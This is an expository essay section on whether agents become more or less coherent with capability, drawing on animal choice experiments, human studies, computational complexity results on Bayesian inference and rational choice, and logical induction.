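None of the arguments so far implies that an agent loses coherence as it becomes more capable. In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that intelligence has, in part, made humans less coherent. Psychologists had repeatedly found that people violate the axioms of rational choice, while Stanovich took the research on other animals to show that these animals mostly satisfy them. He explained this by saying that a simpler mind has fewer ways to be inconsistent.

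One reason simpler agents can look more coherent is that they notice less of the context of a choice. The axioms assume that an option keeps its place in an agent's ranking wherever it appears, but people notice many features of a situation that change what an option means to them. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of several but goes without if only one is left, so the guest's preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse. An animal that notices only the fruit would take an apple both times and look more consistent.

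People also respond to what an action symbolizes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers as unfair. When Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees on a version of the game in 2007, proposers almost always made selfish offers and responders accepted almost anything above zero. Rejecting an unfair offer seems to take extra mental effort. Knoch and colleagues found in 2006 that people accepted more low offers when magnetic pulses disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex.

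Finally, people have desires about their own desires, and the two can conflict. Stanovich's example is John, a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking but wishes he preferred not to smoke. An animal with no desires about its own desires can't have this kind of conflict.

Context and symbolism may make people's preferences hard to describe without making them incoherent. If "the last apple" counts as a different outcome from "one apple of several", the guest is consistent. Similarly, a responder who would rather lose £1 than accept an insult can have VNM preferences over outcomes that include the insult. The chimpanzees' behaviour shows that they cared about their own winnings, not that they were more coherent. John's case is harder to explain away. If he buys cigarettes every evening and throws them out every morning, he wastes money whichever desire we judge him by. An animal without second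 thoughts about its desires could not waste money this way.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Stanovich compared people with other animals. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a more general "hot mess" theory, that the more intelligent any agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave. Pursuing a single well-defined goal strongly constrains behaviour, and Sohl-Dickstein expected more complex systems to find that constraint harder to satisfy.

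To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people who had a PhD or were working towards one, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence. The other six ranked them by coherence. The instructions explained coherence partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed utility function. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the judges the hypothesis.

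Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The judges also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question about coherence differently.

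The survey measures opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that these may reflect how well people understand an agent. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do.

Critics added that the judges may have confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe, but a tree short of water would not learn to pull a lever that dispensed it. More intelligent creatures also act in a wider variety of situations, which gives them more opportunities to look inconsistent.

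The list of institutions is also skewed toward famous ones, and an institution usually has to be clever or well organized to become well known. The list therefore leaves out most institutions that are neither. Among the rest, the cleverer ones can seem less coherent even if cleverness and coherence are unrelated among institutions in general.

The survey also doesn't measure capability in the sense of how well an entity achieves its goals. The judges were told to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity used its intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with ten times the ability of a fully coherent one could waste half of it and still achieve five times as much. One critic replied that developers and customers select AI systems for effectiveness, not raw intelligence,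 so the selection would favour coherence too.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and proposes more objective measures. Researchers could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or time, an animal uses for activities that do not directly serve survival or reproduction. They would still have to decide whether to count play and courtship displays as waste.

### Slime moulds and worms

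The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is evidence against the idea that simplicity makes agents coherent. It is a single giant cell with no brain, which creeps towards food. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes how Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it two foods, one with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal under bright light, which damages the cell. The moulds chose each about equally often. They then added a third food with only 1% oatmeal, also in the dark. Few moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% oatmeal and about 20% chose the 5%.

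This appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a preference between two options not change when a third becomes available. This condition is different from the VNM independence axiom. An agent that is indifferent between two foods can choose either one, so the result counts as a violation only if the proportions reflect how much the mould values each food.

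Beekman and Latty (2015) argue in *Brainless but Multi-Headed* that the mould compares foods with one another instead of giving each an absolute value. Bees, birds, individual ants and people also change their preferences when a poor third option appears, so this way of choosing does not seem to depend on having neurons. Comparing two nearby foods also takes less computation than valuing each separately, so a simple agent has a reason to use the method that makes it inconsistent. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Stanovich's argument.

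Groups can be more consistent than their members. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts the slime mould with colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, whose choice of nest is in some situations unaffected by a third option. The paper examines whether the difference comes from how strongly each system reinforces a choice it has begun to make.

The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, provides some of the best evidence for coherence in simple animals. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held each worm at the border between two streams of liquid, one containing bacteria that were better food than those in the other. The worm could swing its head into either stream, and electrodes recorded how many times it pumped its throat to feed in each. Diluting a stream meant that each pump brought in fewer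 bacteria, just as a higher price means that each dollar buys less food.

The researchers tested 203 worms, about half of which had previous experience of both foods, at seven combinations of prices. In both groups, the average choices contained no contradictions like those of the shopper who bought apples and loaves. But an agent choosing at random would also pass this test 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict their performance on a harder test with eleven combinations, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. They estimated at least a 98% probability that the worms would pass.

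Each worm faced only one combination of prices, so the results show only that the worms' choices are consistent on average. Averaging can hide contradictions that an individual worm would make if it faced every combination.

Passing the harder test would also take very little computation. Any agent passes if the share of its effort it spends on each food depends only on relative prices and never falls as that food becomes relatively cheaper. The worms' average behaviour roughly followed this rule. Their feeding is consistent because the task has only two foods and the rule is simple, so the experiment supports Stanovich's view that consistency can be easy for a simple animal.

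The same species does less well when choosing between smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with a different attractive chemical on each side. They used various doses of seven chemicals, plus a neutral control, and compared all 378 pairs. More than 85% of the time, the worms preferred whichever option attracted them more on its own.

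The worms also had a clear preference cycle. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle could have come from combining individuals with different tastes, as the company board's did, so the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. On the second trial these worms preferred diacetyl, which suggests that differing tastes did not cause the cycle.

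The cause seems to lie in the worms' sensory neurons. Background diacetyl weakens the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and at moderate levels turns it into repulsion, but trimethylthiazole has no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl.

Such cycles were rare. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle. The same simple nervous system produced nearly coherent behavior on most of the choices tested and clearly incoherent behavior on a few.

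### Bees, birds and monkeys

Other animals also follow the rules in only some experiments. In Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), 15 bees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The other 12 made choices consistent with each flower having a fixed value.

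Bateson et al. (2002) report that the few earlier tests of animals had all found violations, including one on gray jays. Twelve wild jays in Ontario could collect one raisin from 28 cm inside a wire tube, two raisins from 42 cm, or three from 56 cm. Going deeper into a tube presumably felt more dangerous. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options. All twelve chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. None had a significant preference for one raisin over three, and a few leaned towards three.

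A simple rule could produce this pattern. A jay might take the safer option unless the riskier one offers much more food. If one extra raisin were not enough but two were, the jay would choose one raisin over two and two over three, but three over one. The rule probably works well most of the time, and it doesn't require the bird to work out exactly how much distance each raisin is worth.

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a third option also changed bees' and jays' preferences between the original two. They concluded that animals are not immune to the context effects found in people. This contradicts Stanovich's claim that animals mostly comply.

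Starlings chose more consistently. Bateson (2002) gave them food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied, and found no overall violations of transitivity. Adding an option also never made the birds more likely to choose an existing one. However, they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when a third option was present. According to Hemingway et al. (2021), added options have also shifted preferences in frogs and fish, but researchers still poorly understand when this happens.

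Some apparent violations may come from well-adapted behaviour. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can still violate transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Food available now may soon disappear, a better option may return, and the current options can indicate what the animal will find next. A third option can therefore change which of the other two is the better choice, even if the animal would never take the third. Such an animal has consistent preferences about how much it eats over a longer period, even though its choices between individual food items are inconsistent.

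Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that an animal's condition can have a similar effect. If birds are hungrier in one part of an experiment than in another, they may want different things in each, and comparing the two parts will make them look inconsistent.

Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, uses findings like these to argue against Stanovich. On Zilhão's reading, Stanovich assumes that natural selection makes animals' choices consistent unless something unusual, such as human mental complexity, interferes. But passing on one's genes is not the same as having consistent preferences. A perfect maximizer of anything is consistent by definition, but this does not show that an animal's choices between particular foods will be. Biologists can often restore consistency by redefining the options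 or the utility function, but the same method would make people consistent too, and even Shah's twitching robot. Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more rational than we are.

Most of these experiments do not involve lotteries. Experiments on monkeys do, so they come closer to testing the full VNM standard. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that monkeys were indifferent between a middling gamble and some mixture of a better and a worse one, as continuity requires. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports a similar result for the values encoded by neurons in the monkey amygdala.

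Independence is harder for them to satisfy. *Risky choice* describes thousands of choices by three rhesus monkeys, including tests like the Allais example, in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. The monkeys seldom reversed their preferences, perhaps because they had much experience with the gambles, but the strength of their preferences often changed. For example, a monkey might choose the safer gamble 80% of the time in one pair and 60% in the other. Noise could explain some of these changes, because gambles with small chances are closer in value and so easier to confuse. But a model in which monkeys give some probabilities too much weight and others too little explained their choices better than expected utility did.

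The changes were about as frequent and as strong as those in people. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, tested 126 people and two monkeys on the independence axiom and also found that the two species chose similarly. Humans are far more capable than monkeys, yet they don't seem clearly more or less coherent on these tasks.

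### Children and adults

Species are hard to compare because each needs its own kind of task, but experimenters can give people of different ages or education levels exactly the same choices.

In 2001 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry published an experiment in which 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and university students chose between bundles of snacks and juice at eleven combinations of prices and budgets. About three-quarters of the 7-year-olds contradicted themselves at least once, compared with a little over a third of the 11-year-olds. The students were about as consistent as the 11-year-olds, even though they are more capable in many other ways. The choices may have been easy enough that further ability made little difference.

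Katzen and colleagues took the harder test for their predictions from this experiment. They predicted that the average worm would pass it, whereas most of the 7-year-olds failed. This doesn't show that worms are more coherent than 7-year-olds, because each child had to make all eleven choices consistently, while the predictions for the worms came from averages over many individuals. Averaging the children's choices in the same way might remove many of their contradictions too.

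Among adults, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues found in 2014 that consistency was related to education and wealth. More than a thousand people in the Netherlands each made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, each with an equal chance of being the only one to pay out. The average score on the efficiency index, which measures consistency, was about 0.88. People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher, and older people lower. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even between people with similar incomes and education.

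If wealth roughly indicates how well people achieve their goals, this supports the view that coherence increases with capability. However, inconsistent choices may not cause lower wealth, since a habit of paying attention could improve both people's decisions in the experiment and their savings.

Stanovich's argument suggests that people who break the axioms may simply have richer values. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in a 2022 study. They asked participants which rules, including several standard axioms, they wanted their choices to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. Many endorsed the axioms and then violated them. When they saw the conflict, they changed their lottery choices more often than they gave up the rule.

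This suggests that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, at least for gambles with no social or symbolic meaning. It gives little guidance about choices like the polite guest's, where context matters. People can also correct themselves by reading a general rule and applying it to a choice they have already made. Slime moulds and other simpler agents lack this ability, which here brings people closer to coherence.

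### How hard the choice is

Age and education may make people more consistent by making a given choice easier. In an experiment published in 2024, Ryan Oprea investigated whether difficulty alone could cause errors that economists usually attribute to risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In a lottery, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In a "deterministic mirror", they would receive the average of all the boxes for certain. For example, if 10 boxes contained $25 and the rest were empty, the lottery gave a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror paid exactly $2.50.

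People tend to overvalue small chances of winning a prize and undervalue large ones. Oprea's participants made similar errors with the mirrors, which involved no risk. A taste for gambling can't explain why someone would value a mirror at $4 when it pays $2.50. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity.

Daniel Banki and colleagues objected in 2025 that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors. Most had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions about the instructions. Those who had made none valued the mirrors close to their true worth, but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. If this is right, part of the pattern comes from risk. Difficulty could still matter, because people may misunderstand an offer when it is complicated. But the experiment is weaker evidence that complexity causes errors with lotteries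 people understand.

More thinking doesn't always make choices more consistent. Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely found in 2009 that people's preferences between products contained fewer cycles when they were encouraged to rely on their feelings. Stanovich cites this as a sign that people may be more consistent when they use simpler processes. The study is some of the best evidence for that view because it compares the same kind of agent on the same kind of choice. But it varied how people used their abilities on a particular occasion, so it doesn't show that more capable people are less coherent.

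The experiments do not show that coherence falls as capability rises. Among people facing the same choices, coherence tends to rise with capability, at least until the choices become easy. Across species there is no clear trend. How hard the choice is for the agent explains more of the results, though not all of them. Worms are consistent when they weigh two foods by a single rule, while jays become inconsistent when they have to weigh food against danger.

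If difficulty is what matters, the judges in Sohl-Dickstein's survey could still be right that more capable agents look less coherent, because such agents take on harder choices. Suppose a child faces only easy choices and gets 10% of them wrong. As an adult, she gets only 2% of easy choices wrong, but half her choices are now hard, such as those about pensions and mortgages, and she gets 30% of those wrong. Her overall error rate has risen from 10% to 16%, even though she handles easy choices better than she did as a child.

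## How much computation coherence needs

These experiments suggest that the difficulty of a choice matters a great deal. Computer scientists measure difficulty by counting the steps a computation takes. Taylor assumes that exact Bayesian reasoning and exact maximization of expected utility need more computation than anyone could supply. By this measure, that is true of large problems in general, but a weak agent may face only small ones.

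### The size of a full set of beliefs

Suppose an agent has opinions about 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is warm and whether a window is open. Its probabilities for the separate facts don't determine its probabilities for combinations of them. For example, two events that each have a probability of 0.5 might always happen together, or never. To cover every combination, the agent needs a probability for each of the 2²⁰ ways the 20 facts could turn out. These probabilities add up to 1, so the last follows from the others, and the agent needs 1,048,575 numbers.

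Each additional fact doubles the size of the table. A robot with opinions about 50 facts, which *Bounded Rationality* calls "an absurdly small number", would need about 10¹⁵ entries. A phone could store the table for 20 facts, but the table for 50 would fill about nine thousand one-terabyte drives. The robot would also have to revise the table whenever it learned something. A million times as much memory would extend the table only from 50 facts to about 70.

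But an agent can store its beliefs more compactly than in a table. In the chapter's example, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that people are on the street. If the window gives no further information about the people once the agent knows the weather, five numbers, instead of seven, determine the probability of every combination. The saving grows quickly with the number of facts. If 49 facts each depend only on whether it is warm, the agent needs 99 numbers instead of the 10¹⁵.

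A Bayesian network specifies which facts each fact directly depends on, and how probable each fact is given those. The network can take up very little memory, but computing an answer from it can still be hard.

### Small networks with hard questions

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard in general. Suppose, for example, that 50 friends each toss a coin to decide whether to come to a dinner party, and the host has a long list of conditions, each about three friends, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home". The network is small, because each condition depends on only three coins. The probability that all the conditions hold is the number of guest lists that satisfy them, divided by 2⁵⁰. Anyone who could calculate this probability could therefore tell whether any such guest list exists, by checking whether the probability is above zero.

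Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT. Finding a guest list that works may be hard, even though checking a proposed one is easy. According to the conjecture P ≠ NP, no method solves every such puzzle in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed the conjecture. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for 3-SAT and thousands of similar puzzles.

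A weak agent might instead estimate the probability that the conditions hold. If it tossed all 50 coins about ten thousand times, its estimate would usually be within 0.01 of the true value. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard once the agent has to account for evidence.

Suppose the dinner goes well if all the conditions hold, and otherwise goes well only by luck, with probability 1 in 2⁶⁰. The agent hears that the dinner went well and estimates the probability that the conditions held. If no guest list satisfies them, the dinner must have gone well by luck, so the probability is 0. If even one does, the good dinner is about a thousand times more likely to have come from the conditions holding than from luck, so the probability is above 0.999. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability would therefore show whether a suitable guest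 list exists.

The example relies on extremely small probabilities. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) notes that its authors' hardness result covers networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. It gives an algorithm that approximates the answer quickly in networks without such extremes, if the agent has observed only a few facts. An agent in a noisy world, where no fact makes another nearly certain or nearly impossible, may therefore need much less computation.

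### Making a list of probabilities consistent

Coherence doesn't require an agent to find the right probabilities, only ones that fit together. But checking whether they fit can also be hard.

Suppose an agent gives each of three guests a 0.5 probability of coming to dinner and is certain that no two will both come. Its opinions about any two guests are consistent, since one might come exactly when the other doesn't, but its opinions about all three are inconsistent, because the expected number of guests would be 1.5 when at most one can come. To check consistency with many guests and many pairs who avoid each other, the agent would have to work out whether any probability distribution over guest lists gives each guest the stated probability and never puts two who avoid each other on the same list.

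George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou studied the general problem in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988). They started with a list of sentences that join basic facts with "or" and "not", and a probability for each sentence. They proved that deciding whether any probability distribution fits the list is NP-hard, even if no sentence mentions more than two facts. The probabilities make the problem hard, since there is a fast method for deciding whether sentences this short can all be true at once.

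The same work also shows that a weighted mixture of possible worlds can produce any coherent list of probabilities, using at most one more world than there are sentences. This helps weak agents, because an agent with coherent opinions about 100 sentences could store them as 101 weighted worlds, however many worlds are possible. The hard part is finding worlds that fit the opinions it already has. This difficulty also gives the agent some protection, because a bettor looking for a Dutch book has to find an inconsistency in its opinions too.

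Letting an agent be uncertain about mathematics doesn't make coherence easy to compute, unless we also excuse the agent from logical implications it hasn't noticed. In one of the approaches that Garber and others proposed, an agent can be uncertain about distant digits of pi and doesn't have to know every theorem, but it still has to get "and", "or" and "not" right. Suppose it treats every combination of the basic facts as possible and calculates its probabilities exactly. It will then give a sentence a probability of zero only if the sentence contradicts itself, so it must be able to recognize every contradiction, however long. That is as hard as 3-SAT, even when the sentences contain no mathematics.

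An agent can be coherent with little computation by picking one complete story about the world, in which each basic fact is either true or false, and being certain of it. To find the probability of any sentence, it checks whether the sentence is true in the story and answers 1 or 0. These answers obey all the probability axioms. But the agent will bet everything it has on the story, and if it observes something the story rules out, it can't update by conditioning, because the formula would divide by zero. A weak agent could therefore be coherent without being open-minded or well informed. The hardness results concern agents that are open to many possibilities or have to fit their beliefs to evidence.

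### Small worlds and simple goals

All these results are about the worst cases in families of problems that grow without limit. They don't establish that any particular problem is hard. An animal tracking five yes-or-no facts needs only 31 numbers, and it can calculate with all of them. Exact inference is also fast in some large networks, such as those where the links between facts form a tree.

Problems of the same size and type vary in difficulty. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that theory can identify the harder cases and that people's performance and effort seem to vary with this difficulty. But people do not seem to decide how much effort to spend before they start, so they may not know in advance which cases they could solve exactly.

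An agent's goals can also make its choices easier. If the robot with 50 facts cares about only 20 of them, it needs 2²⁰ utilities instead of 2⁵⁰. If it also values each of the 20 separately and adds up the values, it needs just 40 numbers. *Bounded Rationality* points out that an agent that values obeying orders highly enough can maximize expected utility by doing as it is told. A very simple agent could therefore have VNM preferences.

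Agents can also find the best action without calculating any expected utilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer observed that someone can catch a ball without computing its path. They can run so that the angle at which they see the ball stays within a certain range, which brings them to where it will land. A rule like this works only for a particular kind of task, so an animal that relies on one may look coherent in its usual surroundings and lose that coherence when an experimenter changes them.

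Designers of artificial agents use similar simplifications. A machine that can be in any of 100 states at each of ten moments has 10²⁰ possible histories. If the probability of each state depends only on the previous state, and in the same way at every step, 9,999 numbers determine the probabilities of all the histories. Even so, exact planning usually takes too much computation, and designers often have the machine plan only a few steps ahead.

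### Shoppers

Checking a shopper's purchases for contradictions takes little computation. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma study tests whose number of steps grows only as the square of the number of purchases. Measuring how inconsistent the shopper is can take much longer, depending on the measure. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, use the smallest number of purchases one would have to delete to remove every contradiction. They found a fast way to compute this number for markets with two goods, but proved that the problem is NP-hard with three.

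It is less obvious whether *being* consistent takes little computation. A shopper with £50 and a long list of items, each with a price and a value to her, may have to compare a vast number of baskets to find the best one. This problem is NP-hard, which seems to suggest that no real shopper could maximize utility.

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They proved in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011) that if any utility function fits a shopper's purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximize. For divisible goods, such as flour, Afriat had already constructed such a function. Its value is the lowest of several linear formulas, one for each purchase, so standard methods can maximize it quickly. As their letter *Complexity and economics* (2011) explains, economists assume only that shoppers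 behave *as if* they maximized some utility function, and behaving that way can be easier than maximizing a particular one.

The proof assumes a finite record of purchases, made at known prices within known budgets, with no risk. The economist also chooses the utility function after seeing the purchases, so the proof doesn't show that the shopper's real goals are easy to pursue. She might have complicated tastes, give up on satisfying them, and follow a simple rule that produces no contradictions. But the result removes one reason to expect a weak agent to fail Afriat's test, because passing it never requires the agent to solve a hard problem.

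### Investors

Modibo Camara, an economist, reached almost the opposite conclusion about choice under risk. Camara's agent makes many decisions at once, such as how to invest in each of hundreds of assets. For each decision, it chooses one lottery from a short menu, and any combination of choices is allowed. With two options for each of 100 assets, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, though describing the menus takes only a few pages.

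Camara calls an agent's choices tractable if some program can make them in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This allows much more computation than a person can do. The choices count as rational if they always maximize expected utility exactly for some continuous utility function, which need not reflect what the agent wants. Camara proves that if P ≠ NP and the decisions are interchangeable, in the way that income from different assets is, then choices that are both rational and tractable must look like narrow choice bracketing, in which an agent makes each decision as if the others did not exist.

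Bracketing is exactly right for an agent whose utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each decision. It can leave any other agent worse off. In Camara's example, someone likes all fruits equally but can eat only one before the rest spoils. For each of two fruits, she chooses whether to receive it on heads or on tails, and one coin toss settles both. She should pick heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees her a fruit. If she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may pick heads for both and get nothing half the time.

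With more fruits, and a wheel with many slots in place of the coin, the best plan leaves the fewest slots without any fruit. Camara shows that an agent that could always find this plan could also solve an NP-hard puzzle, which is to satisfy as many conditions as possible when each is about two yes-or-no facts. The full proof extends this result to every utility function that treats the decisions alike but isn't a sum of separate parts. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore either be indifferent to risk or fail to maximize expected utility on some menus.

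If the decisions are not interchangeable, Camara has to assume a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP and gets a looser form of bracketing. For example, someone choosing where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat can plan the purchases separately for each possible home, and then choose the home. This lets the agent account for some connections between decisions, but only if there aren't too many.

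Camara then considers an agent whose objective is too hard to maximize exactly. For many objectives, the agent does better by breaking the axioms than by obeying them. Suppose an investor values total income by its square root, so each extra pound matters less. A wheel has 102 slots, and for each of 100 assets the investor chooses between two tickets. One pays £1 if the wheel stops on that asset's own slot. The other pays £1 if it stops on either of two slots that all the assets share.

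An investor who brackets, and prefers more money to less, takes the shared slots every time because they double the chance of winning. This gives a 2/102 chance of £100, an expected utility of about 0.20. A "greedy" investor goes through the assets in order, taking earlier choices into account and assuming that all later assets will pay nothing. This investor takes the shared slots for the first asset. For the second, the shared slots would add only 0.41 utility on each of two slots, while the asset's own slot would add 1, so the investor takes the asset's own slot. The same happens for the other 98 assets. The wheel then pays £1 on 101 of its 102 slots, an expected utility of 0.99.

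For objectives like this one, the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility. Under a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no tractable rule that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed share of that best possible value as the number of decisions grows. The greedy rule violates the continuity axiom because it in effect gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. An agent could also compute the choices of both the greedy rule and a tractable, axiom-obeying rule, and take whichever are better by its real objective. It would never do worse than the axiom-obeying rule, and would sometimes do better.

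This counts against the view that greater capability always brings greater coherence. On these problems, when two agents have the same computer, the more capable one can break the axioms while the other obeys them.

This conclusion differs from the one about shoppers partly because the shoppers face no risk, and partly because the two proofs assume we know different things about the agent. A finite record of purchases fits many utility functions, so we can pick one that is easy to maximize. Camara assumes a complete rule for choosing from every menu, including every pair of lotteries, which leaves only one utility function, apart from its scale. The hardness also disappears if the number of menus is finite, because a program can memorize the best choice from each. This exception matters most for weak agents that meet only a few kinds of choice. Camara notes that for problems that keep growing,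 the limit is the same for a child as for an expert with a supercomputer.

Some readers object that worst cases may be rare. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent that gave up after a minute and chose something less good would always be fast, and would make the best choice 99% of the time. Camara replies that this agent is tractable but not rational, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. That reply is fair, but the theorem doesn't show that agents with limited computation must be *far* from coherent, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on one menu in a hundred from one that fails on most of them.

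### Estimates from a few samples

How far an agent falls short of coherence depends on the approximations it uses. A common one is to draw samples instead of calculating probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post by a research group at Princeton University, points out that some distributions are quick to sample even though their probabilities are hard to compute. The dinner party is a simple case to sample before any evidence arrives, because it only requires tossing 50 coins.

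The psychologists Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that people judge probabilities by sampling. To judge how likely rain is, someone might imagine or remember several days and count the rainy ones. A frequency based on so few days is unreliable. If neither of two imagined days is rainy, for example, it would be rash to conclude that rain is impossible. The theory therefore has people move their estimates towards one half, using the formula

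(successes + b) / (samples + 2b),

where a larger b means a stronger correction. With b = 1, this is the estimate a Bayesian would make who had started with every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the true frequencies really are spread out like that, the correction halves the average squared error of an estimate from two samples.

But this sensible correction makes the estimates incoherent. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.15, and someone judges it from ten samples with b = 1. On average, 1.5 of the samples are rainy, so the average estimate is 2.5/12, or about 0.21. Rain with thunder has a probability of 0.10. Under the theory, people may draw fewer samples for combined events, which are harder to imagine. With only two samples, the average estimate is 1.2/4 = 0.30. The person therefore tends to judge rain with thunder more probable than rain, just as most participants in the Linda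 experiment judged it more probable that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. A bettor who sells the person a ticket on rain with thunder and buys one on rain at these average estimates is sure to gain the difference, about 0.092 on two tickets. The arbitrage profit is about 0.046 per unit staked, close to the 0.05 from the forecaster who gave rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5.

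More samples shrink the error. With 100 samples for rain and 20 for rain with thunder, the average estimates are about 0.16 and 0.14, so rain is correctly judged more likely. Drawing equal numbers of samples would also fix the order, but some incoherence would remain. If someone judges rain with thunder and rain without thunder separately, the correction raises both estimates, so their sum exceeds the estimate for rain by b/(samples + 2b) on average. This excess is about 0.08 with ten samples for each estimate and 0.01 with a hundred. In this model, an agent with more computation is more coherent, as Taylor expects, though even the agent with ten samples isn't wildly incoherent.

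The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have a rival theory, in which people count examples from memory but misread some of them. If people misread a fraction b/(samples + 2b), their average estimates are the same as the Bayesian sampler's, so averages for single events can't distinguish the two theories. But drawing more samples, which takes more computation, reduces the Bayesian sampler's incoherence, while someone who misreads one memory in twelve will be just as biased after a thousand memories as after ten.

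The incoherence also depends on the agent drawing new samples for each question and then correcting the result. If it imagined ten days once, remembered them, and answered every question with the uncorrected frequency, its answers would be coherent, because rain with thunder can't occur on more of the ten days than rain does. This takes little computation, but it does require memory. The answers would also be cruder, because anything that happened on none of the ten days would get a probability of zero. If it then happened, the agent would have no samples left for predicting what came next.

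## What logical induction shows about limited reasoners

An agent that judges rain by imagining days becomes more coherent as it imagines more of them. It can't judge the quadrillionth digit of pi that way, because the digit is the same in every situation it could imagine. The best-known theory of how beliefs about such facts should develop is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in *Logical Induction* (2016). Taylor later used the theory to argue that weak agents are not Bayesian.

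### A market in mathematical sentences

In logical induction, a reasoner publishes a price every day for each of a growing list of mathematical sentences. The price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner will buy or sell shares at the day's price. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps a list of the theorems it has proved. By day *n*, it might have found every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

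The traders in this market are computer programs. Each day, a trader takes the date and all the prices so far as input and outputs its orders. A trader counts as efficient if its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Without this condition, traders would buy or sell the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below $0.50" at every possible price. They would buy at any price below $0.50, because the sentence would be true, and sell at $0.50 or more, because it would be false. If their orders change smoothly from buying to selling, there is some price at which they do neither.

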